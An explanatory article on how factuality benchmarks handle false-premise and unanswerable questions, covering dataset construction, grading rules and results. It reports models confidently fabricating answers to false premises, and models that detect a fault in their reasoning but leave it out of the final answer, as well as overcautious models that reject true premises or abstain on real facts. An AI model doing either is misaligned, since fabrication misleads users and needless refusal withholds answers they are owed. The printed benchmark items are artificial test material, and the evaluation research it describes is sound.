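# False-premise and unanswerable questions in factuality evaluation, and the effect of forced answering

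## Factuality tests and questions without an ordinary answer

A factuality evaluation tests how often a language model's statements agree with the facts. In the most common design, evaluators ask the model a set of questions, compare each reply with a reference answer that people chose beforehand, and report the share of replies that match. This works well when a question has one answer that somebody has looked up. But many questions contain a false assumption, leave out a detail needed to answer them, allow several readings, or concern something nobody has found out. People routinely type such questions into search engines, and a few remain even in test sets whose makers tried to remove them.

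### The parts of a factuality test

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI, is a useful example because its makers documented each stage of its construction. One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the reference answer is Michio Sugeno. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues describe the process in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). One person wrote each question, along with an answer and a link to a web page that supported it. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer. If the two answers agreed, the makers kept the question and used the agreed answer in the answer key. To keep the test hard, writers also had to discard any question that OpenAI models answered correctly in all four trial responses.

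In a closed-book test, the model has no documents or search tool and has to answer from what it learned in training. A grader then judges the reply. The grader can be a person or a simple program, but SimpleQA uses a second language model, which receives the reply and the reference answer and assigns one of three grades. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names both men. "I don't know the answer to that question" counts as not attempted. The score can be, for instance, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, or the share correct among those it attempted. This procedure remains in use. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from a model's context into its parameters, prints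 a SimpleQA grading prompt with the same three grades.

A factuality test involves a question, evidence available to the model, a reply, an answer key, a grader and a score. A fault in any of these can appear in the final figure as an error by the model.

Test makers usually guard against this by assuming, and trying to ensure, that each question has one correct answer which the model could give. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues required "a single, indisputable answer". They also ruled out answers that change with time, so a question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. Every question had to be answerable by the end of 2023, which made comparisons fair between models trained on data up to that date. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) argue in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that evaluations of systems that handle both images and text also usually treat every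 item as answerable, which pushes models always to respond.

Even careful screening leaves some faulty questions. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen SimpleQA questions, examined the disagreements by hand, and estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. Some asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, where it appeared in both 2014 and 2015. A 3% fault rate made little difference in 2024, when models missed most of the questions. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that some models score near the top of the scale on SimpleQA, and if a model misses only a few percent of the questions, faulty ones could account for much of its remaining error.

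### What a question takes for granted

A presupposition is a background assumption that has to hold for a remark to be appropriate. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) introduces the concept with the sentence "I love my hedgehog", which presupposes that the speaker owns a hedgehog. A question's presupposition is what must be true for the question to have a direct answer.

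Unlike the rest of what a sentence conveys, a presupposition survives when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. "I don't love my hedgehog" and "Do you love your hedgehog?" both presuppose that there is a hedgehog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) treats this survival, known as projection, as the hallmark of presupposition. Projection explains how a question can contain a false assumption even though the person asking it asserts nothing. Ordinary words such as "the", "when", "stop" and "discover" introduce presuppositions. In "What is the stock symbol for Mars candy?", the definite article introduces the assumption that such a symbol exists, which is false because Mars is not a publicly traded company.

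Philosophers disagreed for much of the twentieth century about how to treat a statement whose presupposition is false. Russell, in *On Denoting* (1905), held that any statement about the present King of France is false, because part of its meaning is the false claim that there is such a king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that such a statement presupposes the king's existence but does not assert it, so if there is no king, "The King of France is bald" has no truth value. By 1964, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson had softened this position. He accepted that people may naturally call "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France" false, since that sentence is about the exhibition and the king is incidental to it.

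The dispute bears on grading. If a model answers "Who is the current monarch of France?" with a name, the reply amounts to a false statement on Russell's account, and the grade "incorrect" fits. On Strawson's original account, the reply is neither true nor false, so a key that allows only right and wrong has no proper grade for it. On both accounts, no name can be correct. A true and informative reply has to address the presupposition by saying that France has no current monarch.

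### Five situations that produce wrong answers

A false premise is only one reason a model may fail to give the answer in the key. The table distinguishes five situations by what a good direct answer would require.

| Situation | Example | What would make a direct answer possible |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" | A different question |
| Fact nobody knows | "Are we alone in the universe?" | A new discovery |
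| Missing context | "What kind of VW Jetta do I have?" | A detail from the person asking |
| Several readings | "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" | A choice between city and workplace |
| Answer unknown to this model | "What is the title of Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation?" | A better-informed model, or a search |

The question about Curie comes from Kim and colleagues, who found in January 2021 that the search engine Bing answered it with "1896". Any year would have been wrong, because giving one accepts the false premise that Curie discovered uranium.

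The question about life elsewhere in the universe comes from SelfAware, a dataset that *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced. The dataset includes as unanswerable only the 1,032 questions that three analysts, working independently, all judged unanswerable. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) calls questions of this kind "known unknowns". Their presuppositions may all be true and their wording clear, but there is no answer to put in the answer key.

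Missing context and multiple readings are similar problems. The Jetta question, a real search query that Kim and colleagues cite, is underspecified because it has one answer, but the person asking has the information needed to settle it. The question about the Obamas is ambiguous because "where" can mean the city (Chicago) or the company (the law firm Sidley & Austin). Wei and colleagues give it as an example of wording that their question writers had to avoid. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between questions that lack key details and questions where the user's intention is unclear. Many queries fit either description, so a test maker has to pick a rule for classifying them.

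OpenAI reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for the dissertation of Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, and three different dates for his birthday, all of them wrong. Both questions are clear, their presuppositions are true, and other people know the answers, so the failure is a limit of the model. In the other four situations, the obstacle lies in the question or the evidence. For example, improving the model's memory would not help it give the year Curie discovered uranium, because she did not discover it.

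*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, formalizes part of this distinction. For a piece of knowledge *k*, let *Q* be the set of question-and-answer pairs that express it. The knowledge is unknown to a specific model if *Q* is not empty but the model assigns the correct answer a probability below some threshold for every pair. It is unknown regardless of the model if *Q* is empty, meaning that nobody could write a valid test item about it. (This second case fits slightly awkwardly with the survey's starting definition, which limits its whole domain to things people know.) In an intermediate case, the model answers some phrasings correctly and fails on others. One wrong reply therefore does not establish that a model lacks a fact, even when the question is sound.

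There are other situations besides these five. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers subjective questions and questions that rely on outdated information.

### Unanswerable from which evidence?

Whether a question is unanswerable depends on the body of evidence as well as on the question. Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, pairs each query with a Wikipedia page. Annotators marked a query as unanswerable if no single paragraph on the page answered it. One such query asked when the second season of *This Is Us* came out on DVD. The Wikipedia page for that season did not give the date, September 11, 2018, but it was available elsewhere.

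Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, searched the web for answers to 450 queries from this dataset that the annotators had unanimously marked as unanswerable. A quarter were ordinary factual questions paired with the wrong page. Of the answers Asai and Choi found to these, 75.6% were on sites other than Wikipedia and 21.8% were on a different Wikipedia page. Another 6% of the 450 needed facts from more than one paragraph, such as a query about how many Indian states have an international border. In 8%, the answer was on the original page and the annotators had missed it. The largest group, at 38%, was queries too vague or ill-formed to have a single agreed answer, so a wider search would not have helped.

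Estimates of how common false premises are also depend on the evidence used to check them. Asai and Choi found false premises in 3% of their sample, while Kim and colleagues, working from the same dataset, found that 30% of 100 unanswerable questions contained a failed presupposition. Part of the gap comes from sampling, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions with words such as "who" and "when". They also judged each presupposition by whether the accompanying Wikipedia page supported it, and a page may not confirm an assumption that is true, whereas Asai and Choi could consult the whole web.

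Even the whole web doesn't contain the answer to every question. One question in Bengali asked for the name of the father of Abdus Sattar Khan, a Bangladeshi space scientist. The annotator could find no document that gave it, though Khan's relatives presumably know it. Correct answers can also change over time. Kim and colleagues used "Who is the current monarch of the UK?" as their example of an answerable question, with Elizabeth II as the answer, which was right in 2021 but is wrong now.

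Closed-book tests should therefore be separated from tests with documents. If the evaluator supplies a passage and tells the model to rely on it, anyone can check whether the passage contains the answer. If the model can search, the relevant evidence is whatever the search returns, which may differ between runs. In a closed-book test, the evidence is the training text, which outsiders can seldom inspect, so test makers rely on indirect signs, such as SimpleQA's cut-off date. (Kim and colleagues use "closed-book" for systems that work from one given document, which is almost the opposite of the usage here.) SelfAware argues that a model plausibly has the knowledge to answer its answerable questions, because Wikipedia can answer them and models train on Wikipedia. This inference is reasonable for prominent facts but weaker for an obscure birthday, where a wrong answer may mean that the model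 failed to retain the date or never encountered it.

A wrong answer to a question that has no ordinary answer may reflect the model's knowledge, its ability to recognise a defective question, or the rules under which it had to reply. In 2021 Google answered "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" with "Thomas Edison". If a language model did the same, the reply would show a correct association between Edison and the lightbulb. It might also show that the model had missed the false premise or, as Gourabathina and colleagues would describe it, had answered a different question from the one it received. But the same reply could come from a test with forced answering, in which a model can't earn credit by abstaining (replying without committing to an answer). Madhusudhan and colleagues count answers to unanswerable items separately from wrong answers to answerable ones, but a plain accuracy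 figure counts both as errors.

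## How false-premise questions are built and graded

To measure how well a model handles false premises, evaluators need questions with premises they know are false and a rule for grading the replies. Both choices affect the result. A model can look careful on crude invented questions but not on natural ones, and the same reply can earn full credit under one grading rule and none under another.

### Where the questions come from

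The most realistic questions come from real users. Two datasets from 2023 use such questions: CREPE takes them from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and (QA)² takes them from search queries. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) reports that about 25% of the questions in CREPE have a false presupposition. People who ask such questions usually believe the premise, so the questions reflect real misunderstandings. However, the labels are uncertain because annotators have to research each presupposition and their verdict depends on the sources they consult, as with the differing estimates by Asai and Choi and by Kim and colleagues. The questions in Cancer-Myth, a dataset about cancer, are somewhat less realistic but have more certain labels, because a language model drafted them and experts verified them.

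Annotators can also write a question based on a known falsehood and pair it with a matching question whose premise is true. For example, "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" could be paired with "When did Marie Curie discover polonium?", whose answer is 1898. If a model answers the polonium question correctly but gives a year for uranium, its mistake comes from the false premise rather than general ignorance of Curie. FalseQA, also from 2023, contains both true-premise and false-premise questions. Labels of this kind are fairly reliable because the writer deliberately included the error. But writers can only include errors they recognise, and these may be easier to spot than the ones that mislead real people.

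A program can insert errors in much larger numbers. Syn-QA² starts from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as pairs of entities joined by a relation, and replaces an entity to create a false premise. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) starts from Wikipedia sentences that have citations. A language model checks that the cited page supports the sentence and converts the sentence into a small graph of entities and relations. Fixed rules then alter the graph by substituting a random surname or country, shifting a date, or changing a quantity. One resulting question is "What geological formation located in Peru contains fossils of Sinoeocrinus lui?" The process produced 1,838 questions, including valid ones, for about $18. Human reviewers checked 200 of them and found that 94.5% met all the quality criteria.

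These rules only guarantee that the question differs from the source sentence. If a fossil species occurs in two countries, swapping one country for the other leaves the premise true. The questions also tend to be long and oddly specific, so they poorly represent what people ask.

Finally, evaluators can ask about things they made up. For *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026), Münch, Safaei and colleagues generated 200 names of bacteria that do not exist, in four groups of 50. The names combine English words ("Amber Field"), combine Latin words ("Solispira lumina"), attach an invented species name to a real genus ("Mycobacterium ferrum"), or attach a real species name to an invented genus ("Temporibacter coli"). For *PhantomBench* (2026), Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 terms and entities, such as "entermolecule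 chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They kept a name only if it never appeared in a text collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This is strong evidence that nothing real has that name, but not proof, since the name may exist elsewhere or somebody may have coined it after the collection ends in 2023.

Models are much more likely to accept an invention when it is plausible. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that mentioned nonexistent software. The models accepted fictional packages for npm, a registry of JavaScript code, on 94% of prompts, but accepted fictional Java interfaces on 33%. They were about seven times as likely to accept a correctly spelled fictional package as a misspelling. An evaluator can therefore change a model's failure rate substantially by choosing more or less plausible names.

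### What counts as a good reply

A model asked the question about Curie and uranium can answer as if the premise were true, abstain without giving a reason, correct the premise, or correct the premise and then answer a repaired version of the question. Three tests from 2026 score these replies differently.

In IRB, the instructions tell the model to reply "False premise question" if the question contains a false assumption and "I don't know" if the model is uncertain. Two language models then grade the reply, and only the label "False premise question" earns credit. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audits a model that runs on users' own devices. Its grading program searches each reply for wording typical of a refusal or a challenge to the premise and counts either as an abstention. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues,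 2026) introduces a dataset called MisFactQA and scores replies from 1 to 5. The table applies these grading rules to the Curie question.

| Reply | IRB | On-device audit | MisFactQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1896" | Incorrect | Confabulation, if the model states a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 | 1 or 2 |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Abstention | No matching score |
| "Curie did not discover uranium" | Correct only with the label | Abstention | 4 |
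| "Curie did not discover uranium. Martin Klaproth did, in 1789" | Correct only with the label | Abstention | 5 |

(A MisFactQA score of 3 is for replies that identify some of the false claims but contradict themselves.)

The last reply is the most helpful but also the hardest to grade, because a false-premise question can usually be repaired in more than one way. Someone who asks when Curie discovered uranium may want to know when uranium was discovered or what Curie discovered. A grader whose key contains only one of those answers could mark down a good reply.

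Graders have two reasons to give a correction more credit than a bare "I don't know". First, the person who receives "I don't know" still believes that Curie discovered uranium, and may now also believe that there is a date the model failed to recall. Second, the reply is weak evidence about the model, because it could come from one that spotted the error, one that knows nothing about Curie, or one that abstains on anything difficult.

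Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions by type and found that some leave the false premise uncorrected. These give no date or place but still imply that the thing exists. They also read 64 abstentions closely and found false claims about related subjects in 11. Their main measure misses both problems because it counts every abstention as a success.

But always requiring a correction would reward overconfidence. A closed-book model with no training data on the name *Solispira lumina* cannot rule out that a microbiologist described the species last month. The accurate reply is "I know of no such species", and graders should give it full credit. Any encyclopedia shows that the premise of the Curie question is false, so graders can reasonably expect a correction there. The amount of credit should depend on whether the evidence available to the model shows that the premise is false or merely fails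 to support it.

### Noticing a bad premise and handling it

A single score may not show whether a model missed the problem in a request or noticed it and responded badly. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) scores noticing and responding separately. It contains 4,623 faulty requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, products and books, each with data about the user and the available items. In one, a user wants a book with a font larger than 12 points, but the data contain nothing about font size.

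Three language models judge each reply. They decide whether it notices the fault, how precisely it locates the cause, and how well it deals with the problem. They also record the strategy: repairing the request or answering conditionally, asking for clarification, refusing, or doing nothing effective. The overall score is

score = *D* × 2*LH* / (*L* + *H*)

where *D* is the share of faults that the model notices. *L* and *H* are its average marks for locating and handling the fault, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and counted only over the faults it noticed.

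Across 11 models, *D* averaged 51.5%, *L* averaged 0.84 and *H* averaged 0.79. GPT-5.5 had values of 59.6%, 0.92 and 0.83, for an overall score of 0.52. Locating and handling every noticed fault perfectly would have raised its score only to 0.60, so most of the loss comes from faults that the replies never mention.

The average covers several kinds of fault, only some of which are false premises in the sense used here. Models identified the fault in 62.9% of requests that contradicted themselves or the data, but in only 10.0% of requests that lacked a necessary detail. The marks for handling faults are also less reliable than those for identifying them. Human annotators agreed with the automatic judges on 95.2% of decisions about whether a reply identified the fault, but on only 71.4% of the marks for handling it.

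A model can also detect a fault without mentioning it in its answer. Seven of the models produced reasoning that Chen and colleagues could read separately from the final answer. In 26.9% of the cases where the reasoning identified a fault, the answer left it out. Chen and colleagues count these cases as unnoticed in their main results because users see only the answer. This is a sensible way to score usefulness, but the resulting detection rate understates how often models recognise a bad premise.

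### How often models play along

IRB's valid and false-premise questions can be compared because they are built from the same kind of material. The version that Do and colleagues tested in February 2026 has 1,000 questions, a fifth of them with false premises. The table shows the share of false-premise questions and of valid questions needing only one step of reasoning that models got right when given five retrieved documents.

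| Model | Valid questions | False-premise questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.0% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.5% | 22.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 2.8% |

The models score similarly on valid questions but very differently on false-premise questions, and poor retrieval does not explain the gap. Do and colleagues separately examined questions that a model had failed without documents but for which the search then found the right documents. In this group, GPT-5 correctly answered 84.4% of the valid questions but only 46.3% of the false-premise questions, while GPT-4.1 correctly answered 87.7% and 3.4%, respectively.

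The strict grading rule may partly explain GPT-4.1's score of 2.8%. A reply earns nothing if it says "I don't know", corrects the premise without using the prescribed label, or silently ignores "Peru" and names the formation where the fossils were really found. The model therefore did not necessarily repeat the false premise in the cases it failed. Models were also instructed to use as few words as possible, which discourages explanation. The figures measure whether a model applies the prescribed label, which is a narrower skill than recognising or correcting a false premise.

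The on-device audit, published in August 2026, avoids this problem by accepting any refusal or correction that its program recognises. Pandey and colleagues tested the language model that Apple lets outside developers build into their apps, which has about 3 billion parameters. On 110 questions with false premises, it abstained 30.9% of the time and confidently made up an answer 69.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 60.0% to 77.3%). Among three other small models, Gemma 3 4B confidently made up answers 26.4% of the time, Llama 3.2 3B 12.7% and Ministral 3B 7.3%. Apple's model refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable control questions, so it was not simply refusing the wrong questions in this task.

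This comparison is weakened by differences in how the models ran. Apple's model used guided decoding, in which the software forces the output into a fixed structure, while the other models ran through an online service. Pandey and colleagues consider this a possible confound. It matters for forced answering because a structure with an answer field may elicit an answer that free text would not. The 69.1% is valid for Apple's model in that configuration, but the format could explain some of the gap between it and the other models.

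The fabricated species test is larger but less direct. Münch and colleagues gave 57 models the 200 invented names and asked them to rate their knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to reply "NA" if the name was not a real species. Any rating other than "NA" counted as a failure. Overall, 33.6% of the 11,399 responses failed. Failure rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% (gpt-5-nano) to 92% (Llama 3.2 3B), and GPT-5 failed on 2.5% of the names.

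*Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* (Münch, Safaei and colleagues) also has a more lenient score, given on the project's website. This score awards three points for "NA", two for claiming limited knowledge, one for the middle rating and none for claiming extensive knowledge. A model that claimed limited knowledge of every invented species would earn two thirds of the available points but fail every item under the strict count. Among the weakest models, the failure rate is about 92% if claiming limited knowledge counts as a failure and about 65% if it does not.

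Neither score shows how a model would answer an ordinary question about one of these species. PhantomBench suggests that it would do worse. Jung and Gonen found that six models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether an invented concept existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, which presupposes that it exists. Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on a smaller set of invented terms, went from 2.8% to 35.0%, but its rates on invented entities such as events and festivals were nearly the same for both questions. A warning that a name may not be real therefore often makes the task easier, and users don't normally give one.

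### Correcting premises that are true

A model that challenged every premise would do well on false-premise questions but be nearly useless on others. In August 2026, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen examined whether methods for detecting false premises push models toward this behavior. They used CREPE, (QA)², Syn-QA² and Cancer-Myth, which all contain questions with and without false premises. On each dataset, they compared plain question answering with methods that instruct the model to look for false premises or that extract and check each presupposition. They tested Gemini 3 Flash and several open models with around 8 billion parameters.

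A language model graded the replies from 1 to 5. For false-premise questions, 1 meant the reply ignored or reinforced the error, and 5 meant it clearly identified the error and explained why it was wrong. For true-premise questions, 1 meant the reply wrongly tried to correct the premise, and 5 meant it attempted no correction. In almost every setting, the methods that did better on false premises did worse on true ones. Plain question answering did best on true premises but rarely rejected false ones.

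Which method is preferable depends on how common false premises are. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen classified 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that about 13 had false premises. They used this share to weight the two scores:

overall score = 0.13 × false-premise score + 0.87 × true-premise score

With these weights, a one-point gain on false-premise questions offsets a loss of only about 0.15 points on true-premise ones. Suppose method A, which tends to challenge premises, scores 4.5 on false-premise questions and 3.5 on true-premise ones, while method B, which tends to accept premises, scores 2 and 5. Method A gets 3.63 overall and method B gets 4.61. Method A would score higher only if more than 37.5% of questions had false premises. In the actual results, plain question answering had the best weighted score, and first asking the model whether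 the question contains a false premise had the worst.

The exact weights are uncertain. A sample of 100 questions is consistent with a true share of about 8% to 21%, and Wang, Shwartz and Gonen expect higher shares in medicine and law, where users know less. The formula also counts a point lost on a true premise the same as one lost on a false premise, but endorsing a patient's mistaken belief about cancer treatment may do more harm than needlessly questioning a correct one. The true-premise scale measures whether the model attempts a correction, not whether its answer is right. These limitations could change which method is best for a particular use, but the trade-off remains.

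The cause appears to be weak fact-checking. To isolate this step, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen gave models presuppositions that people had already written out, so the models only had to judge them true or false. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini 3 Flash without documents rejected 93 of 100 false presuppositions but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Qwen2.5 7B, given all the available passages, rejected all 100 false ones and accepted only 8 of the true ones, which is almost the same score as a program that called everything false would get.

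Better evidence helped in some cases. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 76.3% of true presuppositions and rejected 93.7% of false ones on Syn-QA², but web search did not improve results on Cancer-Myth. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen conclude that the checkers tend to reject whatever they cannot verify. This treats a claim that the evidence doesn't mention as if the evidence contradicted it. A checker with a third verdict for unsettled claims could answer the question and note that the premise is unconfirmed, without telling the user that a true premise is false.

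Without true-premise controls, a model can score well on false-premise questions by being suspicious of questions in general. In IRB's closed-book condition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 39.5% on false-premise questions and Llama 4 Scout scored 31%, both ahead of GPT-5 at 24%. But Do and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout tend to apply the label "False premise question" to any query. In the species test, gpt-5-nano was the best at rejecting invented names, but when Münch and colleagues asked 22 models about real species, it replied "NA" about twice as often as most of the others. Some of those replies may reflect real gaps in its knowledge of bacteria, but its success with invented names probably comes partly from a general reluctance to claim knowledge.

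Controls can also show that a model did not have to miss so many faults to avoid false alarms. Chen and colleagues ran 400 of their faulty requests alongside versions without the fault. Models identified 49.45% of the faults and raised false alarms on only 0.55% of the clean versions, so in that test they could have challenged considerably more requests before wrongful corrections became a serious problem.

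Controls need to be about as obscure as the false-premise questions. If they all concern famous things, a model can pass by abstaining whenever a name is unfamiliar. Jung and Gonen found that models' abstention rates on invented concepts correlated strongly with their rates on rare real ones (0.755) and only weakly with their rates on common ones (0.322). Pairing two versions of a question that differ in one detail, such as uranium and polonium in the Curie example, reduces this risk. Evaluators should also report results for control and false-premise questions separately, so that readers can weight them by how often false premises occur in their own setting.

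## How unanswerable questions are built and checked

A question can be clear and free of false premises yet have no answer in the evidence a model receives. To test how models handle such questions, evaluators have to write ones that look answerable and then confirm that the answer is missing. The second step is harder because proving that a document lacks an answer requires reading all of it, whereas a single sentence can prove that it contains one.

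### SQuAD 2.0 and the clues in its questions

SQuAD is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In its first version, every question could be answered from its paragraph, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question, without checking whether the text supported it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang addressed this in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions to create SQuAD 2.0.

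For each paragraph, paid workers wrote up to five questions that could not be answered from that paragraph alone. Each question had to mention things that appear in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, and the plausible wrong answer was "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

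SQuAD 2.0 uses an F1 score, which gives partial credit when a reply shares words with the reference answer. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns full credit and any other reply earns nothing. The best system in 2018 scored 66.3 on the test set, compared with 89.5 for people. The same type of system had scored 85.8 on the first version of SQuAD. Because 48.9% of the test questions were unanswerable, a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9, which is closer to the best system's score than the human score is. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers that the workers had supplied.

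By January 2021, according to Asai and Choi, several systems had passed the human score. The systems may have become better at reading, but the workers who wrote the questions had also left clues in their wording. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020), Sen and Saffari found that 85% of the SQuAD 2.0 training questions containing "n't" were unanswerable, as were 89% of those containing "never". They then negated every test question, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and counted how often systems still gave the original answer. A system trained on SQuAD 2.0 almost never did, while systems trained on four other datasets often did. The SQuAD 2.0 system may only have learned to abstain when it sees a negative word, rather than to understand negation.

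Asai and Choi measured how well a question's wording alone predicts whether it is answerable by training a classifier that saw only the question. It identified unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions with 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading system that also saw the paragraph reached 94.1%, so many labels could not be predicted from the wording alone. On Natural Questions, the dataset of Google searches, the question-only classifier reached 72.7%, compared with 58.9% for always choosing the more common label. Answerability can be easier to predict for real searches than for invented questions because some searches are recognisably vague or malformed, such as "history of 1st world war in Bangla language".

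This kind of test is easy to run, but its results need to be compared with a baseline. Sen and Saffari also removed the questions entirely, and their SQuAD-trained system still scored 49.5. But half of the questions in the evaluation set were unanswerable, so a system that always abstained would have scored 50.1.

### Deleting a condition

Many later datasets start from a solvable problem and remove something needed to solve it. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) calls a math problem complete if the quantity to find is well defined and the premises allow exactly one value for it. Deleting a premise so that several values fit makes the problem unanswerable.

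*CogMath* (2025) includes an example about a shopper choosing between a pair of boots and two pairs of high heels. The heels together cost five dollars less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much. The problem asks for the price of the boots, and the solution takes three steps:

1. The second pair of heels costs 2 × $33 = $66.
2. The two pairs together cost $33 + $66 = $99.
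3. The boots cost $99 + $5 = $104.

The unanswerable version omits the statement that the heels cost five dollars less than the boots. The first two steps still give $99, but nothing connects that figure to the boots, which could cost any amount. The problem still looks complete because it contains prices and a question about a price. A model that always gives a number might answer "$99", the last figure it can calculate, or "$104" if it has memorized the original.

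A good reply can ask how the two prices are related, or say that the boots cost $99 plus the unstated difference. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks asking for the missing condition highest, then giving a conditional answer, then abstaining.

Tong and colleagues also automated the deletion. A language model splits a problem into its background, conditions and question, and draws a graph showing which conditions each step of the solution uses. The program picks a condition that the answer depends on, removes or alters it, and rewrites the problem so that it reads naturally. An automated check then discards problems that can still be solved. Human experts labelled 556 of the resulting problems and confirmed that 94.4% of those the check had accepted as unanswerable were unanswerable. At that error rate, about 6,700 of the 120,000 problems generated for training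 would be wrongly labelled. The benchmark uses a separate set of 274 problems that people had verified.

The change should remove information without adding a contradiction, because models notice contradictions much more easily than missing details. In the recommendation requests described earlier, they noticed contradictions about six times as often. The rewriting instructions in *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) forbid contradictions.

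Test makers can also reuse flawed problems that were submitted to them and rejected. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, does this with submissions that were missing assumptions or had no unique solution. These problems are realistic because their writers believed they were sound. To earn credit, a model has to point out that the problem is faulty as written. A refusal that doesn't address the mathematics counts as incorrect.

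### Removing or altering the evidence

Evaluators can also make a question unanswerable by changing the evidence instead of the question. Madhusudhan and colleagues did this with questions about images and long documents. They first classified what each question depended on, so that they would change the relevant evidence. They could then mask part of a diagram, hide the page with the answer, distort a table, or add a caption that contradicts the picture. They sometimes changed the question instead, for example by asking about a year the document does not cover.

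Two models then tried each altered item. Madhusudhan and colleagues discarded the item if both models could answer it with a justification and kept it if both called it unanswerable. If the models disagreed, a person decided. This process removed 12% of the items in one part of the dataset and 17% in the other. They acknowledge a weakness in using checkers from the same families as the models under test. The tested models may also miss a clue that the checkers miss, in which case the wrong label would go undetected. Three people therefore reviewed a sample of 200 items from each part.

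Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, created MM-UPD by altering multiple-choice questions about images in three ways. They removed the correct option from 820 questions, replaced all the options in 919 with those from another question, and paired 356 with an unrelated image. A question without its correct option can still be answered from the image, so they give credit to a model that names the missing answer as well as to one that abstains.

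UNK-VQA, another dataset of questions about images, alters an existing collection in five ways. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) used it and MM-UPD to test a method that encourages abstention by adjusting a model's internal activity. The method helped most on UNK-VQA and on mismatched images or options, and less when only the correct option was missing. Success on one type of unanswerable question is therefore weak evidence of success on another, so evaluators should report results for each type.

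### Asking what nobody knows

SelfAware collects questions that its makers considered unanswerable from any source, so it doesn't rely on altered evidence. They started with 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and kept only those that all three analysts agreed were unanswerable, which eliminated almost two thirds. They then sorted a random sample of 100 of the remaining questions into five categories.

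| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completely subjective | 27% | Whether one would rather go into space or explore the deep sea |
| No scientific consensus | 25% | Whether humans are alone in the universe |
| Philosophical | 23% | How God came from nothingness |
| Imagination | 15% | What the fastest transport will be in 2050 |
| Too many variables | 10% | How long $24 lasts at "3 or 5 dollar a week" |

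Only some of these questions are about facts nobody knows. The subjective ones are about preferences, and the example in the last row has a conditional answer of eight weeks at $3 a week or just under five at $5. A model that gives this answer has reasoned correctly, but it may be marked wrong if the answer key requires it to express uncertainty.

People don't fully agree with the labels. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* reports that two volunteers, who had 30 minutes to judge 100 questions, averaged an F1 score of 84.93%. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that someone identifies with the share of their "unanswerable" verdicts that are correct. GPT-4, also tested on 100 questions, scored 75.47%.

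The dataset also includes 2,337 answerable questions from three existing datasets, chosen because they are similar in meaning to the unanswerable ones. Because the two groups contain different questions from different sources, a model could partly separate them by topic or style. With this mix, a model that called every question unanswerable would have an F1 score of about 47%.

### How the "unanswerable" label fails

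Sometimes the answer is missing from the evidence but follows from general knowledge. One SQuAD 2.0 paragraph mentions research on *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague, and a crowdworker asked who discovered it. The paragraph doesn't say, but many people know it was Alexandre Yersin. The "unanswerable" label is correct if the instructions restrict the model to the paragraph. Without that restriction, "Yersin" is a good answer but is scored as an error.

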